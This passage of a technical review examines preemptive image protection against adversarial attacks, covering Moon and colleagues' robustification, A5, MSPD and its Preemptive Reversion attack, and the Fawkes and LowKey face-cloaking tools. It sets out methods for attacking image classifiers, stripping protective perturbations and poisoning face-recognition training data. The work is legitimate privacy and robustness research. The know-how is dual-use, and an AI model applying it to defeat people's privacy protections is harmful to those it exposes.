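The protection worked better against PGD, the attack that the algorithm uses in step 2, than against AutoAttack. Accuracy on strengthened ImageNet photos was 55.79% under PGD alone, almost as high as with no attack, and 47.14% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks was about half as large on unaltered photos. The algorithm therefore seems to tune photos partly to PGD, and a stronger attack than AutoAttack might lower accuracy further.

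Robust classifiers have also improved since 2021. Wang and colleagues measured the rise from 74.0% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10, also at 8/255, using a newer classifier. That classifier withstood most attacks on its own, so the same algorithm had much less room to improve the result.

### Guessing the original

The white-box tamperer in these tests tries to recover the original photo by running Ana's algorithm backwards. The reconstruction starts from the released photo and repeats the same inner attack, but its outer step raises the attacked loss instead of lowering it. The reconstructed photo stays within Ana's budget of the released one. The tamperer then runs an ordinary attack around the reconstructed photo. Because the reconstruction may be slightly off, the researchers tried this last attack with a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the tamperer's budget, and reported the lowest accuracy.

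A tamperer who retraces the steps of Ana's software can come close to reconstructing the original if the software started from it. The reconstruction is much worse if the software started from a random point within her budget, because retracing the steps leads at best to that point, which the tamperer cannot connect to the original.

That point is also usually about as far from the original as the budget allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and nearly all the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions lies just under its surface. If the software picks a point uniformly within a total-distance budget, the point has about a 95% chance of lying at more than 99.9% of the maximum distance. This fits Moon and colleagues' finding that about 80% of the reconstructions lay near the edge of the budget around the true original, and that most of the attacks launched from them ended up outside that budget.

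Even so, the reconstruction attack reduced accuracy somewhat when the budget limited total distance. On CIFAR-10, the matched classifier's accuracy fell from 89.32% to 80.79%, which was still 9.6 points above the standard classifier's accuracy on unaltered photos.

### A deleted original as the yardstick

The white-box figures for per-pixel budgets oddly equal the classifier's accuracy with no attack. A tamperer who knew everything about Ana's method therefore achieved nothing, while one who knew less got the classifier to mislabel some of her photos. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

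Much of the protection in this case comes from how attacks are scored. A white-box attack counts as successful only if the tampered image is misclassified and lies within ε of the original. With a per-pixel budget of eight levels, the attack fails if even one of the image's 3,072 values differs from the original by nine. The attacker has to stay within this limit without ever having seen the original.

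It is hard to see why a real tamperer would care about the budget. It represents a change nobody would notice, but once Ana has deleted the original, nobody can compare the tampered photo with it. At most, she can compare the tampered photo with the version she released. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker's image must be indistinguishable from its starting point and couldn't find a compelling example.

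A fully informed tamperer could also ignore the original and run the grey-box attack, so the realistic figure for the standard classifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is at most 81.70%, not 86.72%.

The tamperer can do better by removing the protection and then using a full budget to attack the result. Wang and colleagues tested this with a shortened, two-round version of the algorithm. They applied the protection to the released photo a second time and subtracted the resulting change from the released photo. In the one-dimensional example, the second application moves 0.8 to 1.3, and subtracting that change of 0.5 from 0.8 gives 0.3. They then attacked the recovered photo with a budget measured from that photo. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the 74.0% for photos with no protection.

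This attack requires the exact network and settings that Ana used, which Wang and colleagues consider unrealistic. The requirement seems more realistic in Moon and colleagues' setting, where Ana computes the protection on the site's own classifier. If she can get a copy of the classifier, the tamperer may be able to as well.

### Why the classifier has to be robust already

In the main tests, both classifiers had some form of adversarial training, which is close to a requirement. Suppose the site labeled photos "dog" only between 0 and 0.8. The safest place for Ana's photo would be the middle, at 0.4, but a tamperer with a budget of 0.5 could still push it out on either side. No starting point is safe unless the region with the right label is more than 1.0 wide, twice the tamperer's budget.

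Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, use a similar picture. Robust training creates valleys wide enough to contain the photo even after both perturbations, and preemptive protection moves the photo towards the middle of a valley. They tested this on handwritten digits, giving the defender and the attacker a budget of 0.1 each on a scale from 0 to 1. On a classifier trained to withstand changes of that size, protection cut the error rate under AutoAttack from 2.0% to 1.2%. On an ordinary classifier it only cut the rate from 89.0% to 86.5%, and a budget four times the attacker's brought it no lower than 85.9%.

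The failure could partly be due to Wang and colleagues' method, which optimises a mathematical bound on the worst case. For ordinary networks, such bounds can be too loose to be useful. But they saw the same failure with Moon and colleagues' algorithm. On two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, it left accuracy under PGD at 0.0% and 2.8%, compared with 0.0% and 2.5% without protection. Wang and colleagues had computed those perturbations on a different network, but their own method did hardly any better with perturbations computed on the target itself.

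Smoothed classifiers can also have wide enough regions, without adversarial training. They add random noise to many copies of a photo and return the most common answer. Moon and colleagues tested them with networks trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, with a total distance of 3.0, strengthening the photos raised accuracy from 8.61% to 57.24% against a grey-box tamperer using a smoothed version of PGD.

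Smoothing also makes it possible to certify a photo, which means showing with high confidence that no change within the budget can alter its label. With more noise, the share of photos that were correctly labelled and certified rose from 55.58% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.68% to 27.89% on ImageNet. The budget is measured from the released photo, and a tamperer who exceeds it can still succeed.

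In either case, Ana depends on a decision the site made before she uploaded anything. Making the classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. One ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier tested by Wang and colleagues labelled 94.8% of these images correctly, compared with 86.72% for the standard robust classifier of Moon and colleagues.

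## Extending that protection to classifiers the user has never seen

Moon and colleagues' algorithm computes every gradient on the site's own classifier, so Ana needs a copy of it, which she will rarely have. If she posts the photo of her dog publicly, several sites may label it, each with a classifier she knows nothing about. Attacks designed for one classifier often work on others, but Frosio and Kautz wrote in 2023 that they did not know whether a photo's protection would also carry over.

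### A guarantee for one classifier

Their own method, A5 (short for "Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks"), ties the protection to a single classifier as tightly as possible. Instead of estimating the worst case by running an attack, A5 computes a bound. It passes every image within the tamperer's budget through the network at once, as a range of values, and keeps track of the lowest and highest score that each label could get. For each wrong label j, the margin is

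m_j = (lowest possible score of the right label) − (highest possible score of label j).

If every margin is positive, no change within the budget can alter the label, whichever attack the tamperer uses. The bounds are conservative, so a photo may be safe even without this guarantee.

A small second network, the robustifier, learns to produce perturbations that raise the margins. It needs no label and processes a photo in one pass. On CIFAR-10, with protection and attack each limited to 8/255, a robust classifier alone left 67.1% of the photos without a guarantee of the right label. The robustifier lowered this to 61.9%, and training the two networks together lowered it to 59.5%. The best result, 42.8%, required a protective budget of 32/255, which visibly raises contrast and colour saturation. Networks that allow such guarantees are also inaccurate, and this one mislabelled 54.6% of the photos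 with no protection and no attack.

A5 works best when the designer controls both the images and the classifier. In one experiment, Frosio and Kautz redrew 62 printed characters and retrained the character reader to match, and the error rate they could guarantee under attack fell from 13.85% to 4.20%. Ana controls only her photos. In *Fast Preemption*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested A5 in that situation. They used the version that trains the robustifier and classifier together, but passed the protected photos to a different robust classifier. Under AutoAttack, it labelled 72.4% of them correctly, compared with 72.8% of unprotected photos. This is a harsh test, because the robustifier had adapted to one particular classifier, but none of the protection seems to have carried over.

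### Three models instead of one

Moon and colleagues use one network to supply the label to protect, compute the gradients and later label the released photo. Wang and colleagues use a different network for each of these tasks. The February 2026 version of their paper calls this method Minimal Sufficient Preemptive Defense, or MSPD.

The labelling network only has to be accurate. The surrogate, which the paper calls the backbone, only supplies gradients. It needs adversarial training, but its accuracy matters much less. The target is whatever network eventually classifies the photo. Ana can choose the first two networks herself, so she also avoids having to run the site's software, which might contain a hidden backdoor.

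The choice of labelling network matters more than one might expect. In one comparison, the target classifier labelled 93.5% of untouched photos correctly. Its accuracy on protected photos fell to 91.9%, even without an attack, when the labels came from Moon and colleagues' classifier, which is right 89.1% of the time. It rose to 95.4% with a labelling network that is right 95.9% of the time, and to 97.2% with the true labels. If Ana has only a few photos, she would do better to enter the label "dog" herself.

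The table shows results from the 2024 version, as the percentage of 1,000 photos classified correctly. AutoAttack targeted two robust classifiers that were not used to compute the protection, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Protection | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 72.8 | 93.0 | 67.0 |
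| Moon and colleagues | 92.0 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 71.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 95.3 | 85.6 | 95.1 | 77.1 |

In the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues extended the tests to 11 models and seven attacks. MSPD beat the earlier method by about 5 points under attack and 3.7 points without one. Much of the 3.7-point gain probably comes from the better labelling network.

### Down the loss, then up and back

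MSPD computes the perturbation in two kinds of step. A forward step lowers the surrogate's loss directly:

x ← x − α · sign(∇L).

A backward step first climbs the loss, as a tamperer would, to reach an attacked image x_adv. It then reflects that image through the point where the climb began:

x ← 2x − x_adv.

In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the two steps give the same result. The forward step moves Ana's photo from 0.3 to 0.8. The backward step moves it from 0.3 to −0.2, and reflecting that point about 0.3 gives 2 × 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.8.

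Forward and backward steps differ in a real image because the gradient changes from place to place. The forward step follows gradients from a region where the surrogate becomes increasingly confident in "dog". The backward step uses gradients from the region where the surrogate favors "cat", "wolf" or "sheep" over "dog", and moves away from all of them. Wang and colleagues describe the forward step as "being right" and the backward step as "not being wrong". In their tests, forward steps worked quickly but fitted the surrogate too closely, so the protection transferred poorly. Backward steps transferred better but needed many rounds. The 2024 version therefore takes one forward step followed by two backward steps.

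At each step, Ana's software makes 20 copies of the current image, adds different random noise to each, computes a one-step perturbation for each copy and averages the perturbations. Averaging should cancel irregularities in the gradient at any single point, but it raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 85.4% with one copy to 85.9% with 20.

The successive changes to the method mainly reduced its running time. A hundred backward rounds with full PGD took about 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Three rounds took 0.7 seconds, and replacing PGD with one-step perturbations cut that to 0.04 seconds. The 2026 version takes 0.02 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 0.26 seconds per ImageNet photo.

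The choice of surrogate had a much larger effect on transfer. With a vision transformer called XCiT as the target and everything else unchanged, protection computed on Moon and colleagues' classifier gave 70.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. A small public network, PreActResNet-18, gave 77.3%. A much larger and more robust surrogate gave only 76.2% and took nearly seven times as long. When each surrogate was also the target, the large one gave 89.9%, compared with 83.3%. Ana therefore can't find the best surrogate just by choosing the most robust network. Wang and colleagues chose theirs by experiment.

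### What two networks have to share

The theory behind transfer comes down to an angle. Let g_s and g_t be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at Ana's photo, and let θ be the angle between them. If she moves the photo by a small perturbation δ directly against g_s, the target's loss changes by about

g_t · δ = −‖g_t‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ.

The perturbation gives no benefit at a right angle and makes the photo weaker at a wider one. In the toy recogniser, networks that agreed on the sign of 60% of their weights had a cosine of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the perturbation kept only a fifth of its effect.

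Wang and colleagues' proof gives cos²θ instead, but it appears to count the angle twice. They project the perturbation onto the target's gradient, which introduces one cosine, and then multiply by a second, although the projected part is already parallel to that gradient. At a cosine of 0.2, the corrected formula gives 20% of the full effect rather than 4%, so the correction helps their case.

Their main assumption is that the two networks share a "vulnerable subspace", which in the proof is a single line along the target's gradient. They also assume that the loss changes smoothly, and they concede that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a safer photo. The argument that backward steps transfer better is weaker because it assumes that gradients from the backward climb overlap with the shared line on average, which is most of what needs proving. The measured results support the claim better than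 the proof does.

Adversarial training makes the assumption plausible, because the gradients of robust networks tend to follow visible features of the object. Ordinary networks often rely on fine patterns that mean nothing to people, and their gradients have almost nothing in common with one another. Protection computed on an ordinary surrogate left accuracy at 0% under strong attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MSPD also cannot protect photos when the target is an ordinary network. Ana does not need a copy of the site's classifier, but she now depends on several unknown sites having made theirs robust.

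No other group appears to have tested MSPD. The closest outside evidence comes from *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, which averaged the adversarial perturbations for the same photo across ten classifiers and compared the average with the photo's fine detail, extracted by a standard edge filter. The cosine similarity was about −0.2, whereas for two unrelated patterns of this size it would be very close to zero. The part of an attack that the classifiers share therefore tends to flatten edges and texture.

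With a single network, the cosine was close to zero. If the ten perturbations have nothing else in common, a cosine of 0.2 for their average corresponds to about 0.06 for each. A shared direction exists, but it accounts for very little of what makes any one network fail.

The paper's remedy is to sharpen the photo slightly before release, which takes one pass of a 3 by 3 filter and requires no surrogate. Across 17 unseen targets, sharpening cut the success rate of attacks by 12.7% on average, and for attacks aiming at a particular wrong label the rate fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. The gains remained when the photos were JPEG-compressed before the attack. At the stronger setting, accuracy on unattacked photos changed by 1.5%.

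Many of these targets were ordinary classifiers, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. But the tamperers didn't have the target either and had to compute their attacks on other networks, which is a much weaker threat than running AutoAttack on the target itself. Sharpening is also easy to undo, since the filter is public and a tamperer only has to guess its strength to invert it almost exactly.

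### Taking the protection off again

Preemptive Reversion, the attack that defeated Moon and colleagues' protection in the previous section, comes from the same paper as MSPD. If P is the protection and x_r the released photo, the tamperer computes

x̃ = x_r − (P(x_r) − x_r) = 2x_r − P(x_r).

The reversal works because protecting a photo a second time changes it in nearly the same way as the first. MSPD starts each run from fresh random noise, so the two changes, δ₁ and δ₂, differ slightly, and subtracting the second gives the tamperer x + δ₁ − δ₂ instead of the original x. The remaining difference gives Ana little protection. With the right surrogate and settings, the reversal cut accuracy under attack from 86.3% to 76.2%. Photos that were never protected scored 74.0%, so only 2.2 of the 12.3 points gained from protection remained.

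Showing that a reversal has failed is harder, because any clumsy processing also lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore deliberately used a poor labelling network, so that the protection steered some photos towards wrong labels and accuracy without an attack fell from 93.5% to 91.3%. Removing the protection also removes these errors, so accuracy goes back up. Reversal with the right surrogate raised it to 93.4%, while reversal with a different network lowered it to 90.6%.

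JPEG compression at 50% quality and a diffusion model, which adds noise to a photo and then generates a clean version, each lowered it to 90.5%, so most of the planted labels survived. Wang and colleagues attribute this to broad, meaningful changes in the protection that a general clean-up tool doesn't treat as noise. This also makes the diffusion model useful to the site. When they used it to clean ImageNet photos after the attack, accuracy on protected photos rose from 77.1% to 82.9%.

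The CIFAR-10 tests used only one strength of each tool, and newer tools may do better. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image models removed two other kinds of protective perturbation, even when the defender had prepared for them.

### A network as a secret key

Wang and colleagues think a tamperer is unlikely to have the right surrogate and settings, because each user can choose her own. The surrogate would then work like a secret key. But an encryption key comes from an enormous set of possible values, and a nearly correct guess is useless. Probably neither is true of the surrogate and settings.

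Few networks are possible surrogates, because a useful one needs adversarial training and good transfer, and it has to run on Ana's computer. Wang and colleagues took theirs from public collections, and most users would probably keep the network that came with the software. If Ana chose from 60 public networks, the tamperer could try them all. Protecting a CIFAR-10 image 60 times takes about 1.2 seconds at MSPD's speed. He could then attack each of the 60 reversed images and keep one that the target mislabels. He may not need to try every network, since a study mentioned earlier found that altered images contain information about the network used to alter them.

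A tamperer may also be able to reverse the protection without identifying the exact surrogate. The proof that reversal fails when the surrogate is unknown assumes that the tamperer uses an ordinary network, whose gradients have almost nothing in common with those of a robust one. A tamperer who knows how MSPD works would choose a robust network, as Ana did.

The proof also measures failure by how far the reversed image is from the original, which can be misleading. Suppose Ana's perturbation and the tamperer's guess are equally long, each has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that protects the photo on the target, and the remaining parts are unrelated. The two perturbations then have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other, and subtracting the guess leaves the image 1.22 times as far from the original as the protected photo was. The subtraction still cancels the parts along the protective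 direction, which to a first approximation were the protection, even though the proof's measure would count the reversal as a failure. The shared direction that lets Ana protect a photo for an unseen classifier would therefore also let the tamperer remove the protection with an unseen surrogate.

This argument rests on the formulas, not on measurements. In the test with planted labels, reversal with a different network failed. That failure is evidence against the argument if the network was robust, but little evidence either way if it was an ordinary one. The obvious experiment is to repeat the reversal with each of a few dozen public robust networks and then attack the results.

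Ana could also train a robust surrogate of her own and keep it private, so that a tamperer could not find it by searching public networks. But the reversal should still partly work for a tamperer who has the same architecture with different weights, according to Wang and colleagues' analysis.

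## Fawkes: altering posted photos to mislead models trained on them

Ana could protect the photo of her dog because the site labelled the same file she had altered, but she can't alter the picture a shop camera takes of her. Fawkes, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020, instead alters the photos she posts online, which a face recogniser may be trained on. If the recogniser learns the wrong features for her face from those photos, it should fail to recognise her in the camera's unaltered picture.

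Fawkes is a form of data poisoning, which corrupts a model through its training data. Shan and colleagues call the perturbation a "cloak" and the company that collects the photos a "tracker". The company's model should still work for people who don't cloak their photos, so the company may not notice the problem.

### Moving a face towards someone else's

The software starts by choosing a person for Ana to resemble. It takes a number of candidates from a public collection of faces and runs their photos and hers through a surrogate network. For each candidate k, it averages the embeddings of that person's photos to find their centre, C_k. The target T is the candidate with the largest value of

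min over x of d(Φ(x), C_k),

where x runs over Ana's photos, Φ(x) is the embedding of photo x, and d is the distance between two embeddings. The minimum picks out whichever of her photos is closest to the candidate, so the software chooses someone whom even that photo doesn't resemble.

The software then pairs each of her photos with a photo of the target, x_T, and looks for the perturbation δ that brings the two embeddings as close together as the budget allows:

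minimise d(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) ≤ ρ.

DSSIM (structural dissimilarity) compares the brightness, contrast and fine structure of two images patch by patch. It is 0 for identical images, and the paper sets the budget ρ at 0.007. In practice the software adds a penalty, λ · max(DSSIM − ρ, 0), to the distance. The penalty is zero within the budget and grows outside it, and a large weight λ keeps DSSIM from going far over.

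In the paper's example, the software altered photos of Gwyneth Paltrow to resemble Patrick Dempsey (Hill, 2020, *This Tool Could Protect Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, New York Times). People still see Paltrow in the altered photos.

Suppose an embedding is a single number. Ana's ordinary photos are at 0, those of another woman, Bea, are at 4, and the target is at 10. Fawkes alters every photo Ana posts so that its embedding is at 9. A recogniser that collects these photos then associates Ana with 9. When the shop camera takes a new picture of her, its embedding is at 0, which is closer to Bea's 4 than to 9, so the recogniser gives the shop Bea's name.

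For this to work, the recogniser's database must include someone like Bea, though not necessarily the target. If the only other person in it were at 20, the new picture would still be closest to Ana's altered photos at 9. Protecting Ana may therefore harm Bea. In their survey of such tools, Wenger and colleagues, who include several of Fawkes's creators, acknowledge that causing a system to confuse a user with someone else could harm that person.

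### The original results

Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of the user's unaltered photos that the trained model misidentified. They used two collections of celebrity photos, PubFig and FaceScrub, and embedding networks with two architectures, each trained on two different sets of faces. In most tests, they left the embedding network unchanged and trained a classification layer on top of it with the collected photos.

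Protection was nearly complete when Ana's surrogate was the same network the recogniser used, but much less reliable when the two differed. Shan and colleagues therefore trained the surrogate adversarially, because perturbations computed on robust networks transfer better to other networks. With a robust surrogate, they report protection of more than 95%, regardless of how the recogniser trained its model. Wang and colleagues later relied on the same property of robust networks to protect photos for unseen classifiers.

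The researchers also tested three commercial services, Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. After receiving altered photos of a person, none of them recognised that person in unaltered photos. Perturbations from an ordinary surrogate were enough against Azure, but Rekognition and Face++ required the robust surrogate. The 100% figure comes from an experiment with a set of only 50 images.

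The claim that protection hardly depends on the recogniser's network has not held up well. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes v0.3, released in July 2020, at its strongest setting. It substantially raised the error rate on only one network, the surrogate that the software itself used. It failed on several networks older than Fawkes, so progress in face recognition can't explain the failure. Their recogniser searched for the nearest neighbour instead of training a classification layer, which may account for part of the difference.

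### Photos that escape the cloak

Some pictures of Ana will be unaltered, because friends or employers posted them or she did so herself years ago. Shan and colleagues report that Fawkes can still provide more than 80% protection when unaltered photos end up in the training data. Shan told the University of Chicago's computer science department that the method keeps working as long as the altered photos outnumber the unaltered ones. He advised people with many old photos online to post more pictures of themselves, all altered.

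Whether this is good advice depends on how the recogniser uses the photos. Suppose it represents each person by the average embedding of their photos. If a fraction f of Ana's photos are unaltered and at 0, and the rest are at 9, her average is 9(1 − f). The new picture at 0 is closer to Bea as long as this average is above 4, which means fewer than about 56% of Ana's photos are unaltered. A trained classification layer is more complicated than an average, but it also draws on all the photos at once, so Shan's rule of thumb is plausible there.

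A nearest-neighbour search does no such averaging. If one of Ana's photos is unaltered and sits at 0, it is closer to the new picture than any of Bea's photos, however many altered photos Ana has added. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues left one of a user's photos unaltered in this kind of search, protection fell sharply.

Even with averaging, the advice can take a long time to work. Someone with 200 ordinary photos online who posts 50 altered ones a year needs four years to reach equal numbers, if nobody else posts any pictures of her in the meantime. UChicago CS also notes that Fawkes has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those that law enforcement uses.

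To counter leaked photos, Shan and colleagues propose creating extra identities called Sybils, a security term for fake accounts that one person controls. Ana opens an account under another name, say Dana, and posts photos of a different person there, altered so that their embeddings land at 0, where those of her own ordinary photos are. A recogniser that collects photos from both accounts then has two names for that region and may label a new picture of Ana "Dana", even if it also has some of her unaltered photos.

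Using decoys is more promising than outnumbering the old photos, because the decoys compete with the leaked photos exactly where the new picture will land. But against a nearest-neighbour search, a decoy has to be closer to the new picture than every leaked photo. Decoys also take more work, because Ana has to maintain a second account that the recogniser will treat as a real person's.

Wenger and colleagues suggest that online platforms could do this work for their users. A platform can alter all the photos on its site, including those a user's friends post. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's creators, suggested to Hill that a platform such as Facebook could do something similar, and a Facebook spokesman didn't rule it out.

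### Moustaches and black eyes

Hill asked the researchers to alter some of her family photos. In the results she looked "ghoulish", her three-year-old daughter seemed to have facial hair, and her husband appeared to have a black eye.

The researchers gave Hill two explanations for how her altered photos looked. First, the person who looks least like the user is usually of the opposite sex, so women get moustaches and men get eye shadow. Second, Shan had made the changes as extreme as possible because Hill wanted to do something that Fawkes wasn't designed for. She uploaded the altered photos to Facebook to see whether it would recognise her. Facebook tagged her in the original but not in the altered version.

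In this test the altered photo was the probe, whereas Fawkes is meant to corrupt the stored photos and leave the probe alone. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, ran a similar test on his own system and told Hill that Fawkes did not interfere with it. Neither result shows what would happen to a system that had learned a person's face from altered photos. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) repeats the confusion, recommending that people test Fawkes by asking a chatbot whether an original and an altered photo show the same person.

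According to UChicago CS, the team had updated the software by August 3, 2020 to prevent the distortions Hill described. The team attributed them partly to outliers in a public dataset. The update evidently didn't solve the problem at the strongest setting. Cherepanova and colleagues, who developed LowKey, still found moustaches and lines on the nose in photos altered by Fawkes, although they concede that their own tool leaves noticeable spots on the skin.

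Part of the difficulty may be that Fawkes measures change with DSSIM, which doesn't account for what a change looks like to a person. A faint shadow on a wall and one of similar strength above a woman's lip could get similar scores, but her friends will notice only the second. In their 2021 survey, Wenger and colleagues accept that stronger protection generally requires more visible changes, a trade-off they say "seems inevitable".

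### LowKey's criticisms

Cherepanova and colleagues made six criticisms of Fawkes in a January 2021 paper, including that its changes to photos are visible. The most basic is that Fawkes is designed for recognisers trained on each person's photos. Large systems generally use a ready-made network and a nearest-neighbour search instead, so they never learn the wrong face in the way Fawkes is meant to make them.

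Fawkes can still work against nearest-neighbour search, because an altered photo enters the gallery with the wrong embedding. In the example with Bea, the method works equally well with and without training. Search is harder to fool, however, because the recogniser needs only one photo that the perturbation failed to move far enough.

Lack of retraining can't fully explain Fawkes's weak results in tests by Cherepanova and colleagues. They report that Azure does update its model on the uploaded photos, yet it still recognised about 74% of the pictures of people whose photos Fawkes had altered.

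A related complaint is that Shan and colleagues mostly used networks trained as ordinary image classifiers, whereas commercial systems use training objectives designed for faces, such as ArcFace's. A perturbation computed on one kind of network may therefore work poorly against the other.

Cherepanova and colleagues also object to the 50-image gallery in the commercial tests. More people in the gallery should help Ana, because the system could mistake more faces for hers, but more photos of Ana give it more chances to find one that the perturbation barely moved. A 50-image test gives little evidence about either effect at the scale of a real search. Even with a perfect score on so few photos, the success rate in general use could be noticeably lower.

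The original evaluation of Fawkes counted only the recognition system's first answer, although police often work from a list of candidates. In Cherepanova and colleagues' comparison, Fawkes lowered Amazon's rank-1 accuracy somewhat but left its rank-50 accuracy almost unchanged.

Their last complaint, that Fawkes had no app for people who don't write code, was already out of date because UChicago CS had announced software for Mac and PC the previous August.

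Shan and colleagues don't appear to have published a point-by-point reply. The closest thing is the survey by Wenger and colleagues, which attributes the disagreement about retraining to different assumptions. Fawkes assumes that the recogniser adds a shallow classification layer, and LowKey assumes that it looks for nearest neighbours. The survey adds that all such tools assume some knowledge of the recogniser's network or matching method, and that researchers still need to find out what happens when that assumption is wrong. Wenger and colleagues thus concede much of the criticism, since Ana can't find out which method a given company uses.

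The survey also limits its scope to systems that operate at scale and don't single out a particular person. It says that current tools would probably fail against a more targeted effort, such as hiring a private investigator. This limit could partly justify counting only the first answer, because checking fifty candidates for every face takes a lot of human work. The justification is weak for police searches, because police looking for a suspect have good reason to do that work.

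### Countermeasures and version 1.0

Shan and colleagues tested several ways a recogniser might disrupt or detect the perturbations, and reported that Fawkes withstood them. Blurring the photos, adding noise and compressing them as JPEGs made recognition less accurate in general, so the company would have to accept more errors on everyone to recognise a few protected users. The treatments in the 2017 game had a similar drawback.

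A company that retrains its network is harder to stop. Ton-That told Hill that Clearview could use altered photos to make its system better at recognizing faces in them. Zhao replied through UChicago CS that this is adversarial training, which he said doesn't work against poisoning. He argued that the company can't tell which of its billions of scraped photos are altered, so training on them would only corrupt its model further.

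Zhao's argument is sound for scraped photos, but the company can also make its own training data. Fawkes is free to download, so anyone can run it on a collection of known faces and train a network on the pairs of original and altered photos, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later did.

Microsoft may have adapted Azure to Fawkes in early 2021. According to *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, a May 2021 MIT Technology Review article reposted on Behance, Wenger's team noticed that some of their images no longer fooled Azure. "It suddenly somehow became robust," she said, adding that they didn't know why. BGR writes that the researchers had found evidence of adversarial training against Fawkes, but Microsoft could also have changed its algorithm for unrelated reasons.

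The team responded in April 2021 with version 1.0, which Wenger said worked against Azure again. According to the release notes, reproduced in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), the new version replaced the surrogate with ArcFace networks, chose among several models at random for each perturbation, and included minor adjustments to make the perturbations smaller. The switch to ArcFace addresses the complaint about ordinary classifiers. The random choice makes it harder for a company to train against one fixed pattern, although the company can still run the new software many times and collect examples of each variant.

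Wenger called the episode a "cat-and-mouse arms race". But the update did not protect copies that companies had already collected, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues soon found newer networks that also resisted version 1.0.

Fawkes's creators were cautious about the future from the start. Zhao expected short-term countermeasures, though he thought tools of this kind would still play a significant role in the long run. Wenger told Hill that people need both technical tools and a privacy law. The 2021 survey is more pessimistic, concluding that no existing tool provides lasting protection against recognisers that keep changing, and that a company which continuously adapts may always eventually defeat tools that corrupt its gallery.

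### Adoption

Fawkes became popular despite these doubts. People had downloaded it nearly 100,000 times by August 3, 2020, more than 500,000 times by April 2021 and over 840,000 times by May 2022, the latest figure available. About 60% of those downloads came before or around the release of version 1.0, and anyone who didn't update kept using an earlier version that barely worked on any network except its own surrogate. Download counts are also weak evidence of regular use. Cherepanova and colleagues measured an average of 54 seconds per photo on a consumer graphics card, so altering 50 photos would take 45 minutes.

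BGR reports that the app was still available for Windows, Mac and Linux in early 2026, but not for phones, and that it was last updated in May 2022. The public code was last changed on August 2, 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

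## LowKey: altering posted photos so that face search cannot match them

Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes mainly to counter companies that train on Ana's photos. A group at the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy released LowKey in January 2021 to counter companies that run a nearest-neighbour search on her photos without training on them.

Ana uploads a photo to the LowKey website, receives an altered version about 30 seconds later and posts that instead. According to the website, the operators delete her photo and email address after processing. But she has to send her unaltered photo to someone else's server, whereas Fawkes runs on her own computer.

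### Pushing a photo away from itself

Fawkes moves Ana's photos towards a chosen person, whereas LowKey has no target and moves each photo's embedding as far as it can from the original's. In the one-number example with Bea, LowKey might move Ana's posted photos from 0 to 9 or to −9. Either move would work as long as the gallery includes someone, like Bea, whose photos are closer to 0. A gallery of a million strangers almost certainly includes such a person, but a gallery of twenty colleagues may not.

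The software looks for the altered photo x′ that maximises

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] / ‖fᵢ(A(x))‖ − α · LPIPS(x, x′).

x is the original photo and f₁ to f₄ are four surrogate networks, so n is 4. The first squared distance measures how far the altered photo's embedding has moved on network i. For embeddings of length 1, this equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so increasing the distance lowers the cosine similarity that a search uses for ranking. Dividing by the length of the original embedding helps keep a network with long embeddings from dominating the sum.

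A stands for the front end, which here crops the face to 112 by 112 pixels. Its operations are differentiable, so the software can trace gradients back through them to the pixels of the original file, whatever its size. Parlayıcı and colleagues note that most later tools omitted this step.

G is a Gaussian blur, so the second distance measures how far the embedding moves if someone blurs the altered photo.

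The last term uses LPIPS to penalise visible changes. LPIPS compares two images using features from a network trained on everyday photos, and it matches human judgement better than comparing pixels. LowKey penalises every change, with a weight α of 0.05, instead of setting a budget as Fawkes does, so some photos end up looking much worse than others. The penalty covers the whole photo, which prevents a visible box around the face.

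The software then takes 50 steps of signed gradient ascent. It doesn't need the random noise that PGD normally starts from, because a blurred copy of the original already has a slightly different embedding.

### Searching among a million strangers

Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey on FaceScrub, which has photos of 530 celebrities and comes with a million photos of other people as distractors. They set aside a tenth of each celebrity's photos as probes and put the rest in the gallery. They altered every gallery photo of 100 randomly chosen celebrities but left the probes unaltered, as a surveillance picture would be.

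They ran the search on two commercial services whose networks they couldn't inspect. The table shows how often each service found the right person.

| Gallery photos | Amazon, rank 1 | Amazon, rank 50 | Microsoft, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Saving the altered photos as JPEGs made little difference. Amazon's rank-50 accuracy rose to 3.8% and Microsoft's rank-1 accuracy to 0.2%.

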